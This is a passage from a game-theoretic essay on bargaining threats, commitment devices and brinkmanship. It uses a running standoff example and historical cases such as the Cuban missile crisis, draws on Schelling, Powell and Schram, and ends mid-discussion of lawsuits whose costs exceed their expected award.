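Binding threats can even leave a player worse off than if there had been no bargaining. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023), a report on cooperation between agents that cannot interact, gives an example without transferable payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium, each player gets 3 points. If they bargained with that equilibrium as the disagreement point, Nash's bargaining solution would give them 4 each. But one player has an action that would cut its own payoff from 3 to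 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If the players can bind themselves to threats, that player gets 4.75 and the other gets 2.5.

Treutlein objects that the model assumes players can commit to actions outside equilibrium, so it may not suit bargaining between people, who often can't. One of the axioms from which Nash derived the solution shows how strong this assumption is. Under this axiom, taking strategies away from a player can never make the game more valuable to that player. In the two-move game, a W that can do 120 points of damage would gain the entire good if it lost the option to yield and S knew this. In Nash's game, losing that option would gain W nothing, because W could already bind itself to resist.

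The details of the bargaining also matter. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) had the two sides take turns making offers, with some risk that the talks would break down. They also studied a version without commitment. Both versions gave results that differed from the standard ones. Houba and Bolt could recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they concluded had been implicit in the standard analysis.

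### Fighting while the talks go on

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, tried to give Nash's solution a firmer foundation. They first formalised a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to select one equilibrium in the two-stage game. They then applied similar reasoning to an infinitely repeated game in which the players can sign contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

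*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) shows why repetition helps. In its model, the two sides play the same game in every period while they negotiate, so a side's threat is the action it takes while it waits. Either side can end the contest by accepting the other's offer, which then becomes an enforceable contract for all later periods. There is a small chance that a side is stubborn. In the simplest version, a stubborn side always makes the same demand, never accepts less, and takes the same action until the other side accepts.

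An ordinary bargainer will imitate a stubborn one, which leads to a war of attrition. It chooses to keep fighting even though fighting hurts it, because stopping would reveal that it is ordinary, and it would then do no better than if it had accepted the other side's offer.

Suppose S and W are in a long war. Each period of fighting gives S 70 points and W −10, while a settlement would divide 100 points per period. S demands 90 and W demands 20. While they hold out, W gets −10 instead of the 10 that S offers, a loss of 20 points per period, and S gets 70 instead of the 80 that W offers, a loss of only 10. Because W loses more by waiting, it almost certainly gives way at the start if both sides are very unlikely to be stubborn. If S instead demands 95 and W asks for 10, S loses 20 points per period by waiting and W loses only 15, so S gives way. Neither side can profitably ask for more than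 Nash's formula gives it.

Abreu and Pearce proved that as the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, each side's payoff approaches its payoff in Nash's threat game. The result holds even if stubborn bargainers follow complicated strategies that change over time, and even if the players aren't especially patient. It requires that each side's possible stubborn types include one that makes exactly Nash's demand and carries out Nash's threat, and that neither side is vastly more likely than the other to be stubborn.

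The need for enforceable contracts is a more serious limitation. Without them, a very wide range of divisions can again be an equilibrium, even if there is a small chance that a party is stubborn.

W must also be able to keep inflicting the harm. A garrison that raids S's supply lines every month fits the model fairly well, but one with a single charge under a bridge does not, because S suffers no further harm by waiting once the bridge has been blown up.

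## Binding oneself in advance

Nash assumed that threats bind but did not explain how a bargainer could make them binding. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, answered that a bargainer can deliberately give up some of its freedom of choice: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Extra options are usually harmless, but in a standoff they can hurt the person who has them because the opponent takes them into account. S attacks an ordinary W because W is free to yield, so W would be better off without that freedom.

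Schelling later called such steps strategic moves, which influence the other side's choice by changing what it expects. Suppose W can do 120 points of damage and can act before S does. W wires its explosives to a sensor that will set them off if S attacks, and leaves itself no way to disconnect the sensor.

| | S stays away | S attacks |
|---|---|---|
| W has no sensor | S 0, W 100 | S 100, W 0 (W yields) |
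| W has the sensor | S 0, W 100 | S −20, W −10 |

With the sensor, S stays away and W keeps the whole good.

If W can do only 30 points of damage, S attacks anyway, and the sensor leaves W with −10 instead of 0. W has to bind itself to something narrower, such as resisting unless S leaves it 29 points. S then gets 71 by agreeing but only 70 by fighting. But if W misjudges S's losses and binds itself to demand 35, S will fight. Schelling also doubted that anyone could seem firmly committed to an arbitrary figure like $2.07½ an hour, unless it followed from some principle such as profit sharing. W may therefore do better to insist on keeping its harbour than on keeping 29 percent of everything.

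### What a binding move requires

Schelling's main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the forfeit were only $3,000, the seller could still hold out for almost $17,000. In the same way, a penalty on W for yielding must exceed the 10 points it would lose by resisting.

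The move must also be irreversible, and contracts are easier to undo than they look. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. The bet helps the buyer only as far as the third party is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

Binding oneself in advance can deter a stronger party only if that party sees the move and understands it. In *Military Threats*, Slantchev describes the case of Cuba in 1962, where the local Soviet commander could launch short-range nuclear missiles on his own authority. Washington didn't know this, so the missiles could not deter an invasion. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did know, and the danger put pressure on him instead.

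Finally, W must act before S has committed itself to attack. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law to describe the last point at which someone could prevent a collision. A binding move works by leaving that chance to the opponent. If S's army can no longer turn back, connecting the sensor only guarantees the explosion.

### Automatic retaliation

The sensor retaliates automatically, whatever W would prefer after an attack, because W no longer has a decision to make. The best-known fictional example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off although nobody in charge wants it to. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* traces the disaster to a tightly connected command system that none of the characters fully understands. Procedures meant to make the system more reliable make it less reliable.

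A false alarm would hurt both sides. The explosion would do S 120 points of damage, and S could then take the good because W would have nothing left to threaten. S would end up at −20 and W at −10, the same as after an attack. If the chance of a false alarm is q, W can expect 100 − 110q points, which is better than the 0 it gets without the sensor as long as q is below 10/11. A party that would otherwise lose everything may therefore accept a very unreliable machine, even though the stronger party bears much of the risk.

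Nuclear powers have been more cautious. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states do not use automation to make their threats of war more credible, because they want to be able to stay out of a war that turns out to be the wrong one. Reiter also disputes the common belief that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known as the Dead Hand, gave a computer the power to launch a nuclear war.

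### Forces with no way out

Soldiers who cannot retreat are more likely to fight. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés had nine of his twelve ships run aground and stripped, and told his men that beetles had ruined the ships. Slantchev notes that Cortés could not otherwise have mustered enough men for the march inland.

An army that cannot retreat can still surrender. The German Sixth Army at Stalingrad held out longer than one might have expected after the Soviets encircled it, but it eventually surrendered. S can encourage a trapped garrison to surrender by promising to treat prisoners well. Slantchev adds that cutting off an army's escape usually also cuts off its supplies.

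W may instead have a powerful ally that can station a few soldiers on its territory. This force, called a tripwire, is too small to stop an attack, but the soldiers' deaths might bring the ally into the war. Schelling repeats Walter Lippmann's comparison of such a force to a jeweller's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar. The tripwire changes S's payoffs rather than W's. If the ally's entry would raise S's losses from 30 points to more than 100, S is better off staying away, even if W itself would yield.

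The weak point of a tripwire is that the ally might not join in. The small American garrison in West Berlin is the standard example of a successful tripwire, but Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025) challenges that reading. It finds that the Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations did not send small contingents to Europe to serve as tripwires. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the United States took steps to make the deaths of its troops, and escalation, less likely. This is evidence of what Washington intended, but Moscow may still have feared that American deaths would lead to war.

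### Delegating the decision

W can also hand the detonator to someone who would rather use it than give in. In one of Schelling's games, a player who moves second gets only 1 point, because the opponent can predict and exploit the response. If the player irrevocably hands its move to an agent with different preferences, the opponent chooses differently and the player gets 5 points. Even if the player has to give the agent some of those points, it keeps 3.

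Schelling cites proposals to give American nuclear weapons to European governments, which might in some circumstances be less hesitant than the United States to use them. In the standoff, W could give command of its fortress to an officer who hates S, and free him from any duty to obey a later order to surrender. W's own payoffs stay the same, but S now has to consider the officer's.

S might bribe the officer, much as the seller could buy off the third party to the bet. An officer who always resists may also refuse offers that W would like to accept. If W can do only 30 points of damage and S offers 20 for a peaceful surrender, the officer would turn the offer down and leave W with −10.

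### Staking one's standing

A government can make yielding worse for itself by announcing publicly that it will never yield. If W's leaders would now lose 15 points of standing by giving in, yielding is worth −15 to them and resisting −10, so they resist. Political scientists call these losses audience costs. Schelling gives the example of union officials who persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than $2 an hour. Management can then see that the officials dare not accept $1.60.

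A promise binds W's leaders only if their audience learns both what they promised and what they accepted. S can therefore weaken the commitment by insisting on secret talks, or by adding issues to the talks until nobody can compare the outcome with the original demand. It can also help W's leaders reinterpret their promise so that they can concede without embarrassment.

A party that is certain to lose faces a further difficulty. Slantchev cites research by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, which found that leaders who fall from power after losing a war suffer a much worse fate than those who fall without fighting one. If the public would take 15 points from W's leaders whether they lost or yielded, resisting is worth −25 to them and yielding −15. Yielding is still better by 10 points, as it was before the announcement, so the announcement does not commit them to resisting.

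The border dispute between India and China shows how a public commitment can convince a stronger opponent and still fail. In 1959 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had to disclose his correspondence with the Chinese government to parliament. According to Slantchev, he presented the dispute as a Chinese intrusion into clearly Indian territory and repeatedly assured the public that the army could expel the Chinese, which it could not. By late autumn he had in effect committed India not to negotiate over the territory. The opposition accused the government of appeasement and demanded to know why it had not thrown the Chinese out. When Nehru invited the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, to talks in spring 1960, he had to argue that talks were not negotiations.

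China believed that Nehru could not back down, and it eventually gave up on negotiating. On 20 October 1962 it attacked and imposed by force what it had earlier proposed to settle by agreement. In the terms of the example, Nehru had ensured that yielding would harm him greatly, but India could not do enough damage to make China prefer the status quo to a fight. China might have attacked even if India had not committed itself, but according to Slantchev the commitment ruled out a settlement that had been available.

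### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can show that they are serious. They can sink costs, by spending something they will not get back whatever happens, or tie their hands, by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they back down.

Suppose W spends 20 points on a military parade. Yielding is now worth −20 and resisting −30, so W still prefers to yield. The spending cannot commit W to resisting, though such spending might reveal that a state is already committed. In Fearon's model it does, because a state that values the good more is both more willing to fight for it and willing to spend more to show this.

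That connection fails if W has no chance of winning, because W cannot keep the good by fighting, however much it values it. W might want to resist for another reason, such as revenge worth 15 points, but a costly parade wouldn't reveal that either. An ordinary W gets nothing if S attacks, so it would spend up to 100 points to avoid an attack. A vengeful W would get 5 points from resisting, so it would spend only 95. The ordinary W could therefore match any parade the vengeful W would hold. Tying hands avoids this problem because any penalty above 10 points for giving in makes even an ordinary W resist.

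Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but at a greater risk of war. In Slantchev's explanation, a state that sinks costs bears them even if its threat succeeds, which discourages some states from threatening at all. Tying hands carries no penalty if the opponent gives way, so more states try it, and those that do cannot retreat if the opponent stands firm. Snyder and Borghard observe that the theory implies audience costs could lock opponents into fighting over stakes that would not otherwise justify a war.

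Slantchev (2005) argued in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that military preparations both sink costs and tie hands. A state pays for mobilising its army whatever happens, so the cost is sunk. The larger army also improves the state's chances in a fight, which ties its hands by making fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

In Slantchev's model, leaving aside any advantage to attack or defence, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total forces. Suppose, unlike in the usual example, that W can win. With 1 unit of force against S's 9, it wins one time in ten. That chance is worth 10 points, but W loses 10 in the fighting, so a fight is worth nothing, the same as yielding. If W mobilises a second unit, its chance rises to 2 in 11, a fight is worth about 8 points, and it will resist. To bring W's chance back to one in ten, S has to double its force to 18.

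This produces some results that Fearon's model does not. Bluffing becomes possible, and keeping the peace may take larger forces than fighting a war. A state may also mobilise enough to commit itself but not enough to make its opponent give way, so both sides prefer war to capitulation.

A party that is certain to lose gains nothing from this improvement in the odds, and adding explosives instead would still leave it with a reason to yield.

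Reiter thinks leaders generally prefer sinking costs to tying hands, because sinking costs leaves them free to avoid war. This fits an earlier finding that Slantchev reports: the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing looked for states that had irrevocably committed themselves in crises and found no unambiguous case. But Reiter's evidence comes largely from the Cold War, when the leaders of powerful states had a great deal to lose by giving up their flexibility. A weak party facing the loss of everything it values has less reason to protect its freedom to yield.

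### How the stronger side can respond

S can try to commit itself first. Schelling describes an invader that sends ahead a force too small to win but too conspicuous to withdraw without humiliation. If W sees that S can no longer turn back, W gains nothing by installing the sensor. S would lose 20 points by attacking a W that resists and can do 120 points of damage, so to commit itself S would need to face a penalty of more than 20 points for turning back. W needs a penalty of only a little over 10 points for yielding. If the largest penalty available to either side is 15 points, only W can bind itself.

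S can also make itself unreachable. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if there is nobody to receive the demand, and W cannot deter S with a sensor that S has never heard of. This works only if S cuts communication, and W knows it, before W installs the sensor. If W has already installed it, S's ignorance only makes an unwanted explosion more likely.

Sabotage can defeat deterrence even if it is not certain to disable the sensor. If the sensor works with probability r and W yields when it fails, attacking is worth 100 − 120r points to S, so S will attack if r is below 5/6. S might cut a cable or break into the control system, and *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that attackers could use the computers in nuclear command systems for spying or sabotage. If S tampers with the sensor in secret, W may go on relying on a threat that no longer deters S.

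Schelling used a Japanese rail strike to illustrate moves and counter-moves. Strikers stopped trains by sitting on the tracks, so that drivers had to either stop or kill them. Schelling suggested that a driver could set the throttle to a slow speed, climb down where everyone could see him, and walk ahead to rejoin the train later. The strikers would then have to move. They could prevent this by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but only if they convinced the driver of this before he left the cab.

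### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose S commits itself to attacking and W connects its sensor, each before learning what the other has done. They then fight, which both wanted to avoid, and S gets −20 and W gets −10. Either would have done better to let the other have the good.

This can happen even if neither is reckless. If W binds itself, it gets 100 points if S is still free to stay away and −10 if S is not. W expects nothing otherwise, so it should bind itself if there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that S is still free. If S expects W to install the sensor eventually, it will get nothing by waiting. Committing now gets S 100 points if it is in time and −20 if it is too late, so it should commit if its chance of being in time is more than 1 in 6. Both conditions can easily hold at once when news travels slowly. Agents that can read each other's programs may face a similar race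 to commit first.

Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" made any offer binding. If people there bargained face to face, the first to speak would win. If they bargained by letter, two people could sign incompatible offers before either letter arrived, and there would be no sale. He thought fear of such a deadlock would make people more reluctant to commit themselves.

Once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment. If S has attacked and the explosives have not yet gone off, disconnecting the sensor and letting W yield would raise S's payoff from −20 to 100 and W's from −10 to 0. But if S knows in advance that they will be able to do this, S has no reason to stay away.

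## Creating a shared risk of disaster

W's sensor makes an explosion certain if S attacks. Schelling described a milder commitment, the "threat that leaves something to chance." W only has to start a process that may end in disaster and that it can't fully control. It doesn't have to choose disaster or make disaster its only option. Strategists call the deliberate use of such a shared risk brinkmanship.

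Saying that one may do something is usually a poor threat. As Schelling pointed out, the threatener is admitting that it hasn't decided yet, so the opponent can guess that it will decide against acting. The exception is when the threatener doesn't know what will happen either. The uncertainty then has to come from something outside its control, such as a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer who panics or a third party who interferes.

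### A three-in-ten chance of a fight

Suppose W demands 6 of the 100 points and starts a process that has a 0.3 chance of ending in a fight unless S concedes. If S holds out and there is no fight, W yields and S takes everything. Holding out is therefore worth 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91 points to S, while conceding is worth 94. S concedes if it believes the risk is real.

W gets 6 points if S concedes. If S refuses, W has a 0.3 chance of losing 10 points, so it expects to lose 3. Creating the risk is worthwhile if W thinks the chance that S will concede is above one third. If W had made the fight certain instead, it would lose the full 10 points whenever S refused, so the chance of S conceding would have to be above five eighths.

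A partial risk is also easier to commit to than a certain fight. Once S has refused, W would prefer to stop the process, because it loses 3 points on average by letting it run. W therefore still needs to face a penalty for stopping, but a penalty of just over 3 points is enough, whereas a certain fight requires one of just over 10.

In return, W has to ask for less. With a risk of r, W can demand up to 30r points, so a risk of 0.3 can get W at most 9. W also has no reason to run more risk than it needs. A risk a little over 0.2 is enough for a demand of 6 points, and W then gains on average if S concedes with a probability just above one quarter.

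As with any threat, giving in must end the danger. If a one-in-eight chance of a fight remained after S conceded, S would get 91 points either way, so it would have no reason to concede.

### How to raise a risk

To raise the shared risk of disaster, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping the conflict under control, such as introducing a new weapon, sending more troops or taking on a headstrong ally. It can't raise the risk just by announcing it. Schelling remarked that a government can't tell its enemy that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today.

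This led Schelling to see that a limited war both imposes losses directly and exposes both sides to the danger of a larger war. A side that is losing the limited war may find that danger more useful than the fighting. Schelling reinterpreted the American troops in Europe as a series of tripwires, each connected to a chance mechanism that could set off general war, so that the daily probability of general war would rise as a Soviet army advanced from one tripwire to the next.

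Threatening a risk of disaster also leaves more room for mistakes than threatening certain disaster. S may be unable to stop its own forces in time, or W may have misjudged what S wants. If W has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of disaster and S goes ahead anyway, W still has nineteen chances in twenty of escaping it. Escaping doesn't discredit the threat, just as, in Schelling's comparison, surviving a turn at Russian roulette is no reason to think the game is safe. A party that still has something to bargain with afterwards may therefore be able to threaten the same risk again.

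### Critical risk

Ellsberg, in his lecture on blackmail, measured a victim's willingness to hold out by its critical risk. This is the highest probability of punishment at which it would still rather refuse than comply:

critical risk = (payoff from prevailing − payoff from conceding) ÷ (payoff from prevailing − payoff from disaster)

If W demands 6 points, S's critical risk is (100 − 94) ÷ (100 − 70), or 0.2. This matches the earlier figure because S concedes when the risk is above 0.2.

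Now suppose either side can end the danger by giving way. W then has a critical risk too. It gets 6 points if it prevails, 0 if it drops its demand and −10 if the two sides fight, so its critical risk is 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.38. It will accept nearly twice as much risk as S.

| W's demand | S's critical risk | W's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
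| 25 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

When the demand is small, S risks 30 points to save very little, while W risks only 10. As the demand grows, S has more to save, and its critical risk rises faster than W's. The two critical risks are equal when the demand is 20 points, the difference between what S and W would each lose in a fight.

If S wants the whole good and W can do 120 points of damage, S's critical risk is 100 ÷ 120, or 0.83. W's is 100 ÷ 110, or 0.91, because W would lose the whole good by giving way and only 10 points more by fighting. W will therefore accept a higher risk of a fight than S will, even though W is certain to lose one.

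### Crises as contests in accepting risk

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, analyses crises between nuclear powers in terms of resolve, the greatest risk a side would run rather than back down. In his basic model, the danger of losing control grows until one side backs down. Each side decides how much risk to accept before quitting, and the side willing to accept more prevails unless disaster comes first. Both sides run the risk that has built up by the time one of them quits. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid.

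If both sides know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute side can't win the auction, and bidding would expose it to a risk of disaster, so it gives way at the start. In the example, S would concede 6 points at once. If W could choose its demand, it could ask for almost 20, compared with the 10 it gets in Nash's game and nothing in the original two-move game. But this assumes that the danger keeps growing until someone gives way. If W could quietly make its explosives safe while keeping up its demand, S would have reason to wait for it to do so.

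Crises occur when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. As neither backs down, each learns that the other is tougher than it expected, until one decides that going on is no longer worth the risk. Leaders in Powell's model are reluctant to raise the risk, and go on only because they are even more reluctant to back down. He therefore considers the caution of leaders in real crises consistent with brinkmanship, though people have sometimes taken it as evidence against it.

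A state's resolve is the greatest risk of disaster it would accept if that guaranteed success, but the risk it runs in a crisis can be far lower. In one of Powell's calculations, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because running more risk would make success only somewhat more likely. Powell also cites a finding by the economist Barry Nalebuff that the total risk doesn't depend on how fast a crisis becomes dangerous, because both sides quit sooner when the danger grows faster.

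A state does better if its opponent thinks it is tough, because the opponent then gives way sooner. Even a cautious W therefore has some reason to seem reckless. But the danger of disaster is greatest when the two sides appear closely matched. If one side seems steadily tougher to the other, the danger first rises, as it becomes less clear who will give way, and then falls.

### Small nuclear states

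Powell applied the model to a confrontation between the United States and a small state with nuclear weapons. The United States decides whether to intervene against the small state, which then decides whether to resist. If it resists, the two states compete over which will accept more risk. The small state would lose any war, but the outcome of the confrontation depends on resolve.

If overthrowing the small state's government is worth 10 points to S and a nuclear strike would leave S at −990, S's resolve is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent. If the government values staying in power at 100, losing power at 0 and a nuclear war at −100, its resolve is 50 percent. S could do far more damage than it would suffer, but it has much less reason to risk any damage to itself.

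Powell concludes that a small nuclear state can generally deter the United States from trying to overthrow its government. When the government's survival isn't at stake, it may be unclear which side is more resolute, and a crisis is more likely. He defines a rogue state as one that is unusually determined to prevail and so willing to run unusual risks. The more confident the United States is that it faces such a state, the less likely it is to intervene.

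This argument requires some real chance of losing control. Powell notes that specialists disagree about how prone new nuclear states are to accidents. Some think their command systems will be worse than those of the Cold War powers, and others think small arsenals are easier to manage, but neither group considers the danger negligible. A small state that could make accidental use impossible would be safer but would lose this source of bargaining power.

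S can respond by protecting itself. Suppose W demands 6 points and S builds defences that would cut the damage from 30 points to 15. S's critical risk rises from 0.2 to 0.4, just above W's 0.38. S is now slightly more resolute than W, but their critical risks are much closer than before. If the two sides are unsure of each other's exact payoffs, each may now expect the other to give way.

Powell found the same effect with missile defence. Defences make the United States more willing to intervene and to press on. Unless they are extremely effective, they also raise the probability that a nuclear weapon will strike the United States, even if American leaders know exactly how well they work. Powell describes his numerical results as only suggestive, but the reason for them is fairly general: a side that would suffer less from disaster is willing to risk it more often.

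### How the balance of forces affects the danger

In Powell's 2003 model, the states can only decide when to stop. In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the danger depends on how well armed they are, because this affects how long they fight.

Schram's model has a defender and a challenger, both with nuclear weapons, who dispute something important but not vital to either. The defender chooses how much to spend on conventional forces, which fixes its probability p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender gives way or fights. At any moment a war may end in a conventional victory or in an accidental nuclear exchange. The conventional rate is α ÷ [p(1 − p)], where α is a constant, and the nuclear rate is n. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore:

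n ÷ (n + α ÷ [p(1 − p)])

Evenly matched armies take the longest to reach a decision, so this chance is highest when p is one half. If α is 1 and n is 0.4, the chance is about 9 percent for an even match, 3.5 percent if the defender's probability of winning is one in ten, and 0.4 percent if that probability is one in a hundred.

This is a problem for a party like W, because if its army collapses on the first day, there is little time for an accident to happen. To make S fear an accident, W has to create the danger before the fighting starts or be able to prolong the fighting. A garrison that can't save a fortress but can hold it for three months may therefore help W in bargaining.

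Deterrence in Schram's model requires that the defender be willing to fight and that the challenger think the territory isn't worth fighting for. Nuclear danger makes war worse for both, so it helps deter the challenger but makes the defender less willing to fight. Let v be the value each side puts on the territory, and k the amount each loses per unit of time at war, including the nuclear danger. With α set to 1, the defender will fight if p is at least 1 − v/k, and the challenger will stay away from a defender willing to fight if p is at least v/k.

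Suppose nuclear danger raises k from 5 to 8. If v is 2, the defender used to need a 60 percent chance of winning to deter an attack and now needs 75 percent, because with a lower chance it would rather give way. If v is 4, the chance it needs falls from 80 percent to 50. Schram thinks nuclear danger probably made West Germany easier to defend, because both sides valued it highly, and may have made deterrence harder in places that mattered less to them.

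Schram contrasts this with Powell's 2015 model, in which greater nuclear danger leads states to use less force. In Schram's model, wars also become rarer as the danger grows, but a state that does fight wants to finish quickly, which may mean using more force. One example is Hungary in 1956, where the Soviet Union sent in 30,000 troops and crushed the revolution in eight days. Nikita Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans hadn't intervened, and Khrushchev said everything had happened so fast that they possibly had no time. Another example is Kashmir in 2019, where India sent more than 40,000 additional soldiers and police as it revoked the region's autonomy.

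Both cases fit the model, but neither shows that nuclear danger was the reason for acting quickly. As Schram acknowledges, a government has many reasons to end a revolution fast. Hungary's revolutionaries also had no nuclear weapons, so the nuclear danger was of a war with the United States, which did not intervene.

The two models also differ on how a state can show its resolve. Schram's defender can show it by spending money on extra arms, and the challenger then stays away. In Powell's model, raising the nuclear risk does a state no harm unless war breaks out, so a resolute state can show its resolve only by sometimes going to war.

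### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of brinkmanship because the danger arose without a war, which is also why Schram's model does not cover it. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) argue that President Kennedy could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over the missiles, but could start a blockade that might lead to one.

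Neither government had full control over what followed. The US Navy mostly kept to its standard blockade procedures, although the defense secretary had told it to act more gently. A local Soviet commander shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. On the same day, officers on a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo, but only two of the three officers who had to agree were in favor.

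To estimate the danger in the Cuban missile crisis, Dixit and colleagues modelled it as a game of chicken lasting thirteen days. Each day, each side chooses whether to concede or hold out. A side scores 1 point for winning, −1 for losing and somewhere between 0 and −10 for disaster, and only that side knows its own score for disaster. One leader in ten would therefore prefer disaster to conceding. If neither side concedes, the chance of disaster that day is 1 percent on 16 October, 20 percent on the 24th, 75 percent on the 27th and 100 percent on the 28th, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect.

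The solution gives the probability that each side will concede on each day. If the crisis lasts until 27 October, each side has about a 21 percent chance of conceding that day, so the chance that both hold out is about 62 percent. Multiplying this by the 75 percent danger of disaster when both hold out gives a 46 percent chance of disaster that day. Over all thirteen days, the chance of disaster is 58 percent.

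Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses, so the 58 percent is best read as what those guesses imply. They chose the middle values to match Kennedy's estimate of a 20 percent chance of war on the day the blockade began. The model also treats an invasion as certain to end in nuclear war, and averages over all the leaders who might have been in charge, not just the two who were. Lower daily dangers would lower the total, although both sides would then hold out longer.

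Estimates of the chance of war made during the crisis differed enormously. Ellsberg, who served on one of the working groups, recalled that he and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. They reasoned that American nuclear superiority would force Khrushchev to back down. Ellsberg hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control, and he later decided that the higher estimates of more senior officials had been right.

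The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, but it still won concessions in return for backing down. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey within a few months. Removing the missiles was a small concession, because they were obsolete and the United States wanted to replace them anyway.

The crisis also shows how hard it can be to promise that the danger will end. Some American generals still wanted to attack after Khrushchev announced the withdrawal, and he could not be sure that Kennedy would restrain them.

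### Whether wars start by accident

Brinkmanship depends on the possibility that leaders will end up in a war that neither side chose. The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that this happens. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a published discussion among political scientists, recounts his 1990 argument that the idea of inadvertent war rested largely on one case, the outbreak of the First World War. In his reading, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to keep the peace in July 1914 and let events take their course. Trachtenberg called this "only an abdication of control" and argued that statesmen had not lost control of events. Other scholars have disputed this account.

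Trachtenberg's work on the Cuban crisis is more favourable to Schelling. Powell cites Trachtenberg's conclusions that leading officials believed nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, that they were willing to accept some risk of it, and that they consciously used this risk to influence the Soviet Union. These findings are compatible with Trachtenberg's doubts about 1914, because S will concede to a risk it believes in, whether or not wars really start that way.

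In a 2022 article, Pauly and McDermott accept that accidents happen but point out that an accident doesn't start a nuclear war unless someone decides to respond to it. A rational leader would presumably decide not to, so war would not seem to depend on chance. Powell had raised much the same objection in 1985. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders are frightened, angry or humiliated in a crisis, and that neither their opponents nor the leaders themselves can be sure what they will do. Schelling pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, either of whom might slip and drag the other down. In Pauly and McDermott's version, the cliff has ledges. A climber who falls lands on one, perhaps injured, and must choose whether to climb back or go further down.

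On this view, W doesn't need faulty machinery. If S attacks, W's commander would do better to yield, but he may be too angry to do so. If S puts the chance of this at 0.3, it faces the same calculation as before, and conceding 6 points is better than attacking. Anger is harder to switch off than a machine, but W also can't regulate it, and it may not stop when S concedes.

Psychology can also weaken the threat. Pauly and McDermott note that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see an opponent's actions as more centrally directed than they are. If S's leaders think they can manage any accident, they will hold out against a risk that ought to make them concede. If they take a nervous officer's mistake for a deliberate attack, they may retaliate while W still hopes to negotiate.

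Joshua Rovner, a contributor to the discussion, suggests that such threats may achieve very little, neither giving the threatener leverage nor causing escalation. Another contributor, Janice Gross Stein, observes that the United States responded to Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine by warning of a severe conventional response if Russia used a nuclear weapon. It neither gave in nor made nuclear threats of its own. This is only one case, and the United States may have judged the risk to be small, but it shows that a stronger party can refuse to concede without answering in kind.

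Researchers have also begun to put language models in the place of leaders. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates how leading models behave in scenarios involving escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that such models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. Powell's model assumes that both sides reason skilfully. Simulations, in which no real city is at risk, are less informative about Pauly and McDermott's account, in which the danger comes from people too frightened or angry to follow their own reasoning.

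## Dividing a threat into small repeated harms

In a single crisis, S has no reason to believe that W will let a dangerous process run unless W faces a penalty for stopping it. Shavell and Spier's proof that a threat gains nothing if carrying it out would hurt the threatener also concerns a harm that can happen only once. If W can instead inflict the damage a little at a time, its threat can succeed even though W would not inflict it all at once, neither side has made a commitment, and each knows the other's payoffs exactly.

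### Lawsuits that cost more than they can win

Some plaintiffs sue even though the case would cost them more than they expect to win, and defendants pay them to drop it. Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, explained this by noting that the costs of a lawsuit generally arise over time rather than all at once.

In his example, the plaintiff expects a judgment of 100, which is the likely award multiplied by the chance of winning. Taking the case to judgment costs each side 140. If the plaintiff had to spend all 140 at the start, it would lose 40 by suing, so the defendant could safely offer nothing.

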